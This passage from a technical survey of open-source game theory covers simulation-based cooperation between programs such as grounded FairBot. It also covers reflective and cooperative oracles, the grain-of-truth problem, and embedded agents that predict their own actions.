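Another obstacle, which forced exploration does not remove, is that an agent may do better by ignoring something it has learned. Suppose an agent sees a fair coin land and then takes either $5 or $10. On heads, it also gets $100 if a predictor who hasn't seen the coin expects that it would have taken the $5 on tails. The best plan is to take $5 on tails and $10 on heads, which averages $57.50. But once the agent has seen tails, it can't win the $100, and once it has seen heads, it can't affect what it would have done on tails, so it takes the $10 either way and never gets the $100. An acausal trader is in a similar position if it already knows that it is the one with something to give.

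An ordinary Bayesian agent can avoid this by choosing its whole plan using the beliefs it held before the coin landed. A logical inductor has no comparable starting point, because its early probabilities cover few statements and may be useless for the rest.

Appel's *UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs* tries to build an inductor whose early beliefs a later version can consult. Such an inductor could also help a powerful agent cooperate with a weak one. The weak agent may cooperate only if it can see that the powerful one will decide by quick, simple reasoning. If the powerful agent instead simulates the weak one and finds that it will defect, both defect. The powerful agent would stay predictable if it deferred to its own early beliefs.

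In Appel's design, a trader betting on a statement can see only the prices of statements no longer than that one, from the same day or earlier. Each price then depends on finitely many others, so a computer can work out one early belief without pricing every statement. The time allowed for a question grows only in proportion to its length, which limits how much extra computing power the later agent can use. The design provides a way to consult early beliefs, but Appel's attempts to build a sensible decision procedure on it ended in "swamps of fiddly technical details".

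## Cooperation by simulating the other program

A program can also predict its opponent's move by running the opponent's code. This needs no proof search and works even on code that nobody understands. The simplest such program simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

If both players submit this program, though, the regress of prediction occurs again. Each call to the other program has to make another call before it can return anything, so neither program ever halts.

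### Grounded FairBot

Oesterheld solved this by giving every call a small chance of stopping. The program, grounded FairBot, has two steps:

1. With probability ε, cooperate without looking at the opponent.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program against grounded FairBot and copy its action.

The post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* writes it in a few lines of Python.

When two copies meet, each call stops with probability ε and otherwise makes one more call. The probability that the chain is longer than n calls is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so the programs halt with probability 1. The first call always happens, and with probability 1 − ε it starts a new chain with the same average length. The average length N therefore satisfies N = 1 + (1 − ε)N, which gives N = 1/ε. If ε is 0.1, the average chain has ten calls (the original program and nine nested simulations),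 and only about one chain in 200 is longer than 50 calls.

The last call in the chain always cooperates, because a call can end the chain only by cooperating. Every call above it, up to the original program, copies the call below it, so two instances of the program always cooperate with each other.

To see whether a player could gain by submitting something else, suppose Column's program cooperates with probability x against grounded FairBot. It gets the same input in a simulation as in the real match, so it can't cooperate only when grounded FairBot is simulating it. Row's grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)x. Column starts from 1, gives up 1 with probability x, and receives 2 whenever Row cooperates. Column's expected payoff is:

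1 − x + 2[ε + (1 − ε)x] = 1 + 2ε + x(1 − 2ε)

If ε is below one half, Column's expected payoff rises with x, so Column does best by always cooperating, for a payoff of 2. Two grounded FairBots are therefore in program equilibrium. If ε is above one half, Row cooperates so often without simulating Column that Column does better to defect. This limit depends on the payoffs. In another game Oesterheld considers, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3, and ε can be as high as two thirds.

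Grounded FairBot is slightly exploitable because it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. If ε is 0.1, DefectBot gets 1.2 on average and grounded FairBot gets 0.9. Reducing ε to 0.01 cuts DefectBot's average payoff to 1.02, but increases the average chain between two grounded FairBots to 100 calls.

### Borrowing strategies from repeated games

Grounded FairBot resembles tit for tat. Its blind cooperation corresponds to tit for tat's first move, and the simulation's result corresponds to the opponent's last move. Other repeated-game strategies can be turned into programs the same way. With probability ε the program plays the strategy's opening move, and otherwise it simulates the opponent and responds to the result as the strategy would. For example, in a game with several degrees of cooperation, the program could always be slightly more cooperative than its opponent.

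Oesterheld proves that these programs inherit properties of the original strategies, such as how far an opponent can get ahead of them. In a repeated game that ends after each round with probability 0.1, tit for tat falls 3 points behind a constant defector in the first round and draws every later round. The game lasts ten rounds on average, so the gap is 0.3 points a round, the same as the gap between DefectBot's 1.2 and grounded FairBot's 0.9.

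The method works only for strategies that use just the opponent's last move. Grim trigger, which defects forever once the opponent has defected, requires the whole history. "Win-stay, lose-shift" requires both players' last moves, because it repeats its own last move if the opponent cooperated and switches if the opponent defected. A program that ran more than one simulation to get this information might never halt.

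### Three or more players

In the seemingly natural extension to three players, each program simulates both of the others and may never halt. If ε is 0.1, each call makes 1.8 further calls on average, those make 3.24, and the number keeps growing. Cooper and colleagues prove that when ε is below one half, the probability of ever halting is at most ε/(1 − ε), which is one in nine here.

Simulating one other player is sometimes enough to sustain cooperation. In one three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, each player either gives everyone 1, including themselves, or keeps 2. If every program simulates one of the others at random and copies it, the result is an equilibrium as long as ε is at most one third. Defecting punishes both other players, so a program doesn't need to know who defected first. In another game, player 1 can punish player 2 or player 3 only by taking 3 from that player and giving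 it to the other. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees it defect, player 2 may have defected first or may be retaliating against player 3. If it was retaliating, punishing it would reward player 3 for defecting.

Cooper and colleagues' solution is to make all the simulations stop together. Every program receives the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1, and looks for the first number below ε. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04. Three numbers come before 0.04, so the program acts as if three rounds of a repeated game have already happened. It reconstructs them as follows:

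1. For the first round, it removes three numbers and runs every player's program, including its own, on the rest of the list. The list now starts with 0.04, so each program plays its opening move without simulating anyone.
2. For the second round, it removes two numbers. Each program now sees one earlier round and responds to it.
3. For the third round, it removes one number, and each program sees two earlier rounds.

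The program then chooses its real action based on all three rounds, so it can use any repeated-game strategy, including grim trigger. Many of the simulations are duplicates, and if the program runs them all, its expected running time is infinite when ε is small. Storing each result makes the expected time at most polynomial in 1/ε, provided the program's strategy is quick to compute.

With a shared list of random numbers, a folk theorem holds for these programs with any number of players. They can reach every feasible outcome that gives each player more than their threat point, even one that requires joint randomisation. Unlike Tennenholtz's programs, they never compare texts. Each program also has private random numbers, but a simulation flags any program that reads them, so the others can punish it.

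The players still have to agree on the list. In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (2026), host Daniel Filan objects that the world has many public sources of randomness and it isn't obvious which one to use. Oesterheld, the guest, accepts this as a drawback that grounded FairBot doesn't have. The programs still halt if they use slightly different values of ε, but their match no longer corresponds exactly to a repeated game.

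### Without shared randomness

If each program has only its own random numbers, it can pass them to the programs it simulates. But the history it simulates is then fictional, because the other real programs are simulating different histories. One program may punish a defection that occurs in its simulation, while in another program's simulation everyone cooperates.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs, this doesn't matter. The effects of giving and receiving add up, so a player's average payoff depends on how often the others defect, not on whether they defect at the same time. Cooper and colleagues prove that in all games with this property, programs without shared randomness can reach every outcome that players could achieve by randomising independently, as long as it gives each player more than their threat point.

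In other games, the programs cannot sustain some outcomes. For example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if they all cooperate. If one defects while the others cooperate, the defector gets 14 and the others get nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, each of the three gets 9 whatever the third does, but a lawyer hired by only one pirate cannot stop a defector. With shared randomness, the programs can sustain 10 each.

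Without it, pirate 1 can gain by defecting with probability 3/4. The other two each notice with probability at most 3/4, independently of each other and of what pirate 1 does, so both hire a lawyer at most 9/16 of the time, and often when pirate 1 is cooperating. Pirate 1 averages at least 10.75. The others could punish by defecting instead, but pirate 1 would still get 14 from each defection and average about 10.66.

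No program that relies only on running the others can solve this, provided the programs still halt when one player deviates. On any run, each program simulates the others to some depth. A pirate can choose to defect only on runs that reach a certain depth, and the others notice only on runs that go deeper. To deter pirate 1, pirate 2 would usually have to simulate more deeply than pirate 1, but deterring pirate 2 would require the reverse.

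Running more simulations helps in some games. Suppose Row has $3 and can send it to Column, which doubles it to $6. Column can then keep it all or return $4. If Row's program simulates Column's once and sends the money only if the simulation returns the $4, Column does best by returning it three quarters of the time, which earns it $2.25 on average, compared with $2 if it always returns the $4. If Row's program runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if both return the $4, Column does best by always returning it. These simulations can't cause an infinite regress because Column's program doesn't simulate any other program.

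### Paying to simulate

In all these examples, the simulating program is committed to rewarding cooperation. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies a simulator without this commitment. This simulator can give up some payoff to learn the other player's action, and then does whatever is best for itself. Simulation doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting is best for the simulator whatever it learns. It can help in games where the simulator's only reason not to cooperate is that it doesn't trust the other player.

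In the main example, Alice considers letting an AI system from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000. If the system cooperates, she and Bobble gain $25,000 each. If it defects, she loses everything and Bobble takes $150,000. Without simulation, Bobble is likely to defect, so Alice declines. Suppose she can simulate the system for $7,000. If she always did, Bobble would always cooperate, but then she could save the $7,000 by trusting the system without simulating it, and Bobble would be tempted to defect again.

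In the resulting equilibrium, Bobble defects 7% of the time. Simulating then saves Alice an average of $7,000 in losses, exactly what it costs. She simulates with probability 5/6 and trusts Bobble without simulating with probability 1/6, so Bobble earns an average of $25,000 whether it defects or cooperates. Alice gains $16,250 on average. If the price of simulating fell to $1,000, Bobble would defect only 1% of the time, but Alice would still simulate with probability 5/6, because that probability depends only on Bobble's payoffs. The equilibrium in which Bobble defects and Alice walks away still exists.

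In other games, simulation can help one player but not the other. It can also hurt both if their cooperation depends on the simulated player being able to keep something private.

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) shows that the benefit of simulation can disappear if the simulated player uses randomness that the simulator cannot predict. In its example, Alice and Bob gain $20,000 each if Bob's robot cooperates, and Alice loses $100,000 to Bob if it defects. Alice can learn only how likely the robot is to cooperate by simulating it. She gains on average by trusting a robot that cooperates just over 5/6 of the time, so Bob has no reason to submit one that cooperates more often. But her profit is then too small to cover the cost of simulating, so she stops simulating, and the only equilibrium is that they make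 no deal.

Alice does better if she also has the option of trusting the robot partially, which gains her $10,000 if it cooperates and loses her $25,000 if it defects. To earn her full trust, Bob then has to keep the robot's cooperation rate above about 88%, which leaves Alice enough profit to pay for a cheap simulation. Grounded FairBot doesn't need a partial-trust option because it is committed to copying the move it sees in its simulation, so an opponent that defects slightly more often gets slightly more defection in return.

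### Agents who may be in a simulation

Players without such commitments can still cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma if they cannot tell whether they are in a simulation. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) imagine a device that simulates a match between two AI agents and shows them the result before they play.

A single simulation is not enough for cooperation. Agents who have watched one know that they are in the real match and can no longer influence each other's choices, so both defect regardless of what the simulated agents do.

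Now suppose the simulated agents also watch a simulation first, and so on, with a 1% chance at each level that the device runs no further simulation. Both agents use grim trigger, cooperating unless they have seen a defection. An agent who has seen only cooperation has a 1% chance of being in the real match, where defecting would gain it 1. Otherwise it is in a simulation, and its defection would cause defection at every level above, so its real counterpart would get 1 instead of 2. Defecting therefore has an average gain of 0.01 and an average loss of 0.99. Cooperation remains stable as long as the chance of stopping at each level is at most one half, which is also the limit on ε for grounded FairBot.

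Kovarik and colleagues prove that if agents care only about what happens in the real match, the set-up is equivalent to a repeated game, with the deepest simulation as the first round and the real match as the last. The folk theorem for repeated games carries over to any number of players, along with its unfair equilibria. For instance, one agent could demand to exploit the other whenever the number of nested simulations is divisible by ten. Kovarik and colleagues expect players to use the device only if they all expect to gain from it.

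A known limit on the number of simulations prevents cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent that has seen the maximum number knows it is in the real match and defects. An agent that has seen one fewer cannot influence that decision, so it also defects, and the same reasoning applies to every smaller number.

The agents must also be unable to tell a simulation from the real match. This is easy to arrange if they are programs that receive a list of numbers and return the size of a charitable donation, which a trusted third party then pays. If they had to send the money from their owners' online bank accounts, the simulation would need convincing copies of the banks' systems.

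Kovarik and colleagues contrast this with superrationality. Their agents cooperate because the other player may be watching, so the argument does not depend on treating one's own choice as evidence about someone else's.

### Simulation and proof

A completed simulation is itself a proof of what a program does, as Duclaux and colleagues point out, and programs that simulate can cooperate with programs that search for proofs. Oesterheld shows this for grounded FairBot and the original FairBot, using Löb's theorem:

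1. If PA proves that grounded FairBot cooperates, FairBot cooperates, by FairBot's definition.
2. If FairBot cooperates, so does grounded FairBot, because it either cooperates without looking or copies FairBot.
3. So if PA proves that grounded FairBot cooperates, it does cooperate. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves that grounded FairBot cooperates.
4. FairBot finds that proof and cooperates, and so grounded FairBot cooperates too.

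The match with CIMCIC doesn't need Löb's theorem. CIMCIC searches for a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's, and this follows directly from grounded FairBot's definition.

PrudentBot needs a small change to cooperate with grounded FairBot. It cooperates only with opponents that provably defect against DefectBot, but grounded FairBot defects against DefectBot only with probability 1 − ε, so PrudentBot defects against it. If ε is 0.1, PrudentBot gets 1.2 and grounded FairBot gets 0.9. If PrudentBot instead requires opponents to defect against DefectBot at least 90% of the time, both programs cooperate and each gets 2.

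Grounded FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which looks like the fault PrudentBot was designed to correct. On AXRP, Oesterheld gives a reason to be careful about exploiting CooperateBot. Suppose Column chooses at random from a series of programs. The first is CooperateBot, and each later one cooperates only if Row's program cooperates with the one before it. If Row defects against any program in the series, Row gains 1 when Column picks that program but loses 2 when Column picks the next. If each program is at least half as likely as the one before, Row gains nothing by defecting against CooperateBot. Oesterheld still thinks that exploiting CooperateBots is usually better in a tournament, where many entrants write bad programs.

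Filan considers grounded FairBot's repeated calls wasteful, because the length of a proof that two programs cooperate doesn't depend on ε. Oesterheld agrees, but suggests that a good compiler could recognise the pattern and skip most of the calls. Running a program can also take far less computation than searching for a proof, unless the program is slow. For example, simulating DupocBot requires running its whole proof search.

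Rewriting an opponent's code without changing what it does never affects grounded FairBot's choice, though it may change the running time. Such a rewrite doesn't affect FairBot's choice either, unless proofs have a length limit and the rewrite makes cooperation too hard to prove within it. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network, while simulation only requires running it.

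Two grounded FairBots would never halt without randomness, whereas FairBot needs none. In games with more than two players, simulation may also need randomness that all the players share. Oesterheld is fairly confident that a full folk theorem also holds for proof-based programs with shared randomness, but knows of no paper that proves it.

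## Reflective oracles: perfect mutual prediction and Nash equilibrium

Reflective oracles use randomness to avoid chains of simulations altogether, rather than to stop them as Grounded FairBot does. Programs that share such an oracle can learn how likely each is to take any action, without running each other's code or searching for a proof. No computer could serve as a reflective oracle, but the idealisation shows what players would do if predicting each other took no computation.

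Binmore argued in 1987 that perfectly rational machines were unattainable because a machine could predict its opponent perfectly, but not while playing the game itself. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) quotes his argument and shows that randomness can avoid this problem.

### What the oracle answers

A query consists of a program M and a fraction p between 0 and 1. M may toss coins and consult the same oracle. For now, suppose M always halts and outputs 0 or 1. The question is whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p.

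- If the probability is above p, the oracle always answers 1, for "yes".
- If the probability is below p, the oracle always answers 0, for "no".
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, or choose between them at random in any proportion.

The oracle's answers are independent of each other, even when a program repeats a query. A program can narrow down another program's probability by asking about 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4, and so on, but it can never confirm an exact value.

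That last limitation prevents paradoxes. For example, a program L could ask the oracle whether L outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is 1 and 1 if the answer is 0.

1. If L output 1 with probability above 1/2, the oracle would always answer 1, so L would always output 0. This is a contradiction.
2. If L output 1 with probability below 1/2, the oracle would always answer 0, so L would always output 1. This is also a contradiction.
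3. So L outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2. The oracle is then free to randomise, and it must answer 1 exactly half the time, because L outputs 1 whenever the answer is 0.

An oracle that had to give a definite answer to every query could not correctly predict L. Even a halting oracle, an imaginary device that decides whether any ordinary program halts, cannot in general predict programs that consult it.

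### Why such an oracle exists

The oracle's answers have to be consistent for every program at once, including programs that ask about each other in circles. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a consistent set of answers exists:

1. Start with a complete guess, which gives every program a probability of outputting 1 and every query a probability of getting the answer 1.
2. Revise the answers. If a program's guessed probability is above p, the answer becomes 1, and if it is below p, the answer becomes 0. If the two are equal, any probability is allowed.
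3. Revise the programs' probabilities by looking one step ahead in each run. A coin toss gives the average of the two possible continuations. An oracle query gives an average weighted by the guessed answer, and a program that has halted gets 0 or 1 according to its output.
4. Find a guess that counts as a permitted revision of itself. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which John Nash used in 1950 to prove that equilibria exist, guarantees that there is one.
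5. For such a guess, following each program's run step by step shows that the guessed probabilities are the true ones. The answers therefore obey the oracle's three rules.

Kakutani's theorem requires that any mixture of two permitted revisions is also permitted, so the oracle must be able to randomise when the probability equals p. If it couldn't, the guess for L would keep flipping between 0 and 1.

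The proof doesn't show how to find the oracle's answers. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a program that approximates them. At stage k, the program assigns answers to the first k queries, rounded to multiples of 1/2ᵏ, and tests them by running the programs involved for k steps. If it can't extend its answers consistently, it goes back and changes earlier ones. It revises the answers from each stage only finitely many times, so the approximations converge to a reflective oracle. This makes the oracle *limit-computable*, which means that a program can produce ever better approximations but can't determine how close the current one is.

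### From best responses to Nash equilibrium

Suppose Row has two actions, 0 and 1, and that payoffs have been rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Row works out what each action would earn by fixing its own action and leaving Column's program unchanged. Call the two expected payoffs u(0) and u(1). Row then needs a program E that outputs 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2

The probability that E outputs 1 is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better for Row. Row asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2 and takes the answer as its action. Column does the same with its own program.

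The two programs refer to each other without causing a regress, because E runs Column's program, which makes a single oracle query and halts. With more than two actions, a player can compare the first two, then compare the better one with the third, and so on.

If one action is better, the oracle always returns it, and if the two are equally good, it may randomise. Each player therefore gives positive probability only to actions that are best against the other player's actual probabilities, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium with randomised strategies. Fallenstein and colleagues also prove the converse, that for every Nash equilibrium of the game, some reflective oracle leads the players to it.

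When a game has several equilibria, the choice of oracle determines which one the players reach. The definition of a reflective oracle doesn't favour better equilibria, but cooperative oracles add such a preference. In the model, each player treats the other as just a hard-to-predict part of the environment, and Fallenstein and colleagues say that players are no more fundamentally special than rocks or clouds.

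In matching pennies, Row wins if the coins match and Column wins if they differ. A win is worth 1 and a loss 0. Let action 1 be heads, and suppose Row plays heads with probability r and Column with probability q. Row's expected payoff is q from heads and 1 − q from tails, so its program E outputs 1 with probability (q − (1 − q) + 1)/2 = q. By the same calculation, Column's program outputs 1 with probability 1 − r.

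If q were above 1/2, Row would always play heads. Column would then always play tails, making q zero. If q were below 1/2, Row would always play tails and Column would always play heads, making q one. So q must be 1/2. Column must then be indifferent between heads and tails, so r is 1/2 too. Modal agents with no source of randomness had no equilibrium in this game. Here the oracle's answers supply the randomness, and neither player tosses a coin.

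### Perfect prediction in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Now let action 1 be cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the standard payoffs, Row earns 1 less by cooperating than by defecting, whatever Column does. Dividing the payoffs by 3 so that they lie between 0 and 1 makes the difference −1/3, so E outputs 1 with probability (−1/3 + 1)/2 = 1/3.

Since 1/3 is below 1/2, the oracle returns 0 and Row defects. Column defects for the same reason, and each gets 1. There is no tie, so every reflective oracle gives the same result. The result is also the same if the two players' programs are identical, because each player varies its own action while holding the other's fixed.

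Prediction alone does not produce cooperation. FairBot cooperates when it predicts that its opponent will cooperate, whereas the oracle players use their predictions only to choose a best reply. If Row ran CooperateBot instead, Column would predict its cooperation and still defect.

The same oracle can support cooperation if the players follow a different rule. If each player matches the other's probability of cooperating, every shared probability from 0 to 1 is consistent, including 1, where both always cooperate. The problem is then how to select one of these probabilities, rather than how to overcome an incentive to defect.

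### The grain-of-truth problem

So far, each player has known the other's program. Players who start out uncertain must learn from experience, and a Bayesian learner can only learn what its initial beliefs allow for. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied infinitely repeated games in which every player sees all past moves. They proved that play comes to resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by switching strategies, if each player initially gives positive probability to the strategies the others are actually using. They called this condition a *grain of truth*.

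A simple class of strategies satisfies it. Each strategy cooperates until a fixed round or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. One strategy has no fixed round and defects only if the opponent does. A player who believes its opponent uses one of these strategies does best to cooperate until the opponent seems likely to defect soon, and then to defect first. That plan is itself a strategy in the class. Two such players either cooperate forever or eventually both defect forever.

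But if the class also includes tit for tat, the best strategy may no longer be in the class. Adding that strategy changes what the players believe about each other, which changes their best strategies again. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best replies to beliefs about the class. Several impossibility theorems suggested that no such class exists.

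Leike and colleagues solve the problem by using the class of all strategies that a program with access to a reflective oracle can compute. This class includes every ordinary computable strategy. Such a program can also compute a player's weighted average over the whole class, because the oracle supplies a definite probability wherever a program might fail to halt. The player can then find the best reply to that average by comparing payoffs as before. The Bayesian player's own strategy is therefore in the class, and other Bayesian players can give it positive probability.

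This doesn't guarantee good play if the players don't know what game they are in. Leike and colleagues give an example with repeated matching pennies. Row repeats heads, heads, tails, while Column always plays heads, so Row wins two thirds of the rounds. Row could win every round by always playing heads, and Column could win every round by playing the opposite of Row's pattern. But each believes that if it departs from its routine, it will very probably earn nothing from then on. Both therefore keep to their routines and never find out that this belief is false.

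Thompson sampling avoids this trap. The player picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. This makes all players explore enough to approach a Nash equilibrium in any computable game, even one they did not know they were playing.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) returns to the case that Kalai and Lehrer posed. Two of its authors, Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor, also wrote the 2016 paper. According to the new paper, the earlier one did not fully formulate or prove a solution for Bayesian players in known games. The new paper supplies that proof, extends the limit-computable oracle to players with more than two actions, and drops the earlier claim that players must know their opponents are Bayesian.

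One of the impossibility theorems assumes that for every randomised strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that takes only actions the randomised one plays with at least some minimum probability. The oracle-based class does not satisfy this assumption, because it contains a strategy that goes through the list of all programs and at step t does the opposite of the oracle's prediction for program t. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, so each one differs from this strategy at some step.

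Wyeth and colleagues make only modest claims about what the convergence theorem implies for any single encounter. A Bayesian player who has seen an opponent favour "rock" will play "paper", and has no reason to play an equilibrium strategy before the learning is done. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium that players approach may be mutual defection. When they do cooperate, as in the small example above, they do so because defecting would bring punishment later.

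The theorem also assumes that all players consult the same reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify. They speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

### Agents that predict their own actions

The oracle players assume they can vary their own action while the rest of the world stays the same. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) drops this separation. Its agents hold beliefs about whole "universes", each describing the agent's behaviour together with its environment, including any other agents. An agent therefore predicts its own actions as well as its observations.

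The agent therefore evaluates an action by first updating its beliefs as if it had learned that it took the action, which gives less weight to universes in which it would probably have acted otherwise. It then calculates its expected payoff under these updated beliefs. In effect, the agent acts as though its choice decided which universe it lives in. Within each universe, the agents still choose independently, and neither choice causes the other. Philosophers call this evidential decision theory, whereas the oracle players followed causal decision theory.

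Suppose an agent in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma assigns a 40% probability to both players cooperating, 40% to both defecting, and 10% to each of the two outcomes in which only one cooperates. Before considering its own action, the agent gives its opponent a 50% chance of cooperating. That chance is 80% given that the agent itself cooperates and 20% given that it defects.

| | Expected payoff from cooperating | Expected payoff from defecting |
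|---|---|---|
| Agent that ignores the evidence of its own action | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Embedded agent | 1.6 | 1.4 |

The embedded agent cooperates. With the standard payoffs, it cooperates whenever doing so raises the probability that its opponent cooperates by more than 50 percentage points. If the four probabilities were 35%, 35%, 15% and 15%, the increase would be 40 percentage points, and the agent would defect.

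The extreme case is the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the agent has proof that its opponent is an exact copy. Cooperation then earns 2 and defection 1, as in Rapoport's argument. Meulemans and colleagues extend the idea to agents that are only similar, perhaps because developers built them from the same base model or because they independently arrived at the same solution to a problem. The agents don't need access to each other's code. The effect depends on how much information an agent's beliefs about its own behaviour carry about its environment, which Meulemans and colleagues measure as mutual information. In the 40% example, this is about 0.28 bits. If it is zero, an embedded agent behaves exactly like an ordinary one, so it defects.

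Meulemans and colleagues argue that some coupling of this kind follows from Occam's razor. A universe containing two copies of one program takes fewer words to describe than one containing two unrelated programs, so a prior that favours simple descriptions gives it more weight. They prove that under such a prior the mutual information is always positive. Cooperation here requires much more than that, since the opponent's probability of cooperating has to shift by more than one half.

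### Embedded equilibria and what they assume

Agents of this kind need not settle into a Nash equilibrium. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's strategy is best given its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others, and what happens does not contradict those beliefs. The idea draws on dependency equilibria, which define rational play through such correlations. Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents with a grain of truth come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium in repeated games. The agents reach the stricter *embedded equilibrium*, which requires them to take account of the true similarities between them, only under additional conditions.

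The difference matters because an agent never tests its beliefs about actions it doesn't take. Two quite different agents could cooperate indefinitely because each is wrongly convinced that if it defected, the other would too, and two similar agents could defect indefinitely because neither believes that its own cooperation is evidence about what the other will do.

Self-prediction makes this problem worse. As an agent learns its own habits, it may become almost certain that it will cooperate. Its estimate of what would happen if it defected then depends entirely on universes it considers nearly impossible. Meulemans and colleagues assume a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that the agent's beliefs never rule out any possible history. This guarantees that the estimate exists, but not that it is accurate. The logical-inductor agent that took $5 forever had the same weakness.

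The twins cooperate because they use the evidential rule, not because they predict themselves. An agent with the same beliefs about universes would defect if it evaluated its actions causally, by not updating on its own action. Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for choosing the evidential rule. It allows cooperation that the causal rule prevents, and it fits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily represent interventions. The first reason assumes much of what a sceptic about Rapoport's argument would dispute. The framework adds an account of where the correlation between agents could come from and how an agent could learn about it without reading any code.

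In a one-shot game, however, the agent has no long history to learn from, only its prior and whatever evidence it already holds about its opponent. Taking similarity into account never makes the agent's predictions worse on average over its own prior, but it can slow learning in universes where the other agents are less similar than the agent expected.

Finally, the agent's hypotheses must include the universe it inhabits, which contains the agent and its whole reasoning process. Meulemans and colleagues meet this requirement both by extending reflective oracles to embedded agents and by introducing a "reflective universal inductor", a predictor whose hypotheses include programs that use the same predictor. They prove that such an inductor exists. Either way, the mutual predictions are consistent because the agents rely on a common idealised device, and there would need to be some reason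 for distant agents who have never been in contact to share one.

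## Cooperative oracles: choosing Pareto-optimal outcomes

If two programs use a reflective oracle to match each other's probability of cooperating, every shared probability p from 0 to 1 is consistent. Each player gets 1 + p on average, so both do best when p is 1. But an oracle that leads both to defect is as valid as one that leads both to cooperate.

A small change to the programs would remove the bad answers. If each cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε and otherwise matches the other, as grounded FairBot does by simulation, only p = 1 is consistent. But each program then also cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Any program that reacts only to its opponent's probability of cooperating faces this tradeoff. To be unexploitable, it must never cooperate with an opponent that never cooperates, which makes mutual defection a consistent answer for two copies of it.

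*Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant 2017), joint work with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon, proposed changing the oracle instead. Each program has a utility function, perhaps written as a comment in its code. A cooperative oracle gives a set of answers that is Pareto-optimal for the programs involved among all the consistent sets. For the two matching programs, this means p = 1. The oracle still has to answer truthfully and the programs still follow their code. It therefore cannot help two players who simply take their best replies, since mutual defection is the only consistent answer for them.

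### Whose preferences count

Pareto optimality must be judged only "for the programs involved." Suppose a third party has no move in the game, and its payoff is minus the sum of the two prisoners' payoffs. The three payoffs always add up to zero, so nobody can gain without someone else losing, and every outcome is Pareto-optimal, including mutual defection. An oracle that serves all programs always faces this problem, because for every program with a utility function there is another with the opposite one.

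A later post in the *Cooperative Oracles* series solves this by tracking which players refer to which. A player depends on those who appear in its utility function or in its rule for choosing actions, and on everyone they depend on in turn. The third party depends on the prisoners, but they depend only on each other. A change of outcome is a *stratified Pareto improvement* for a player if it meets three conditions:

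1. The player gains.
2. Nobody the player depends on loses.
3. Anyone who doesn't depend on the player acts as before.

Moving both prisoners from a 50% chance of cooperating to certain cooperation is such an improvement for Row. The third party's loss doesn't count, because Row doesn't depend on the third party. Moving them back does not count as such an improvement for the third party, because it hurts the prisoners. A *stratified Pareto optimum* is a consistent outcome that leaves no such improvement for anyone, which here means mutual cooperation. The third condition matters because one oracle serves every game at once, and improving the result in one game should not hurt players in an unrelated one.

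With finitely many players, a stratified Pareto optimum always exists. One can start with a group of players who depend only on each other, choose a Pareto-optimal outcome for them, hold it fixed, and move on to the next group.

With infinitely many players, there may be no group to start from. For example, an endless row of players might have no first member, with each player wanting to output 1 as often as possible. Each player must output 1 with half the probability of the player before, unless that probability is 0, in which case any probability is allowed. In a consistent outcome, either everyone uses probability 0, or everyone up to some point uses 0, the next player uses any positive probability, and each later player uses half the probability of the one before. Some player further back could then switch from 0 to 1 and gain, while the players it depends on still use 0, so every consistent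 outcome can be improved for some player.

An *almost stratified Pareto optimum* only has to be, for each player, a stratified optimum or a limit of outcomes that are stratified optima for that player. Such an outcome always exists, and in the example it is the one in which everyone uses 0. For any given player, a sequence that starts with 1 somewhere further back leaves no room for improvement, and the player's probability shrinks towards 0 as the start moves back.

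This is also the worst possible outcome for every player in the row. The post defends the definition by arguing that players' responses vary continuously, so an objection to an outcome should survive small changes in that outcome. The stronger notion applies if the chain of dependence has a beginning.

The definition of dependence is a more practical weakness. A commenter changed the example so that the third party decides which prisoner gets an extra 10⁻¹⁰ of payoff. Everyone then depends on everyone else, the payoffs still sum to zero, and mutual defection is optimal again. The objection was accepted in a reply, but no solution was offered. Garrabrant had already called the notion "clunky" because it is based on which programs a piece of code queries rather than what the code computes.

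### Bargaining between players who disagree about fairness

Matching works well for players who both want an equal split. But if Row matches Column while Column always cooperates 1 percentage point less than Row, only mutual defection is consistent. The players lose all the gains from cooperating because their demands differ slightly.

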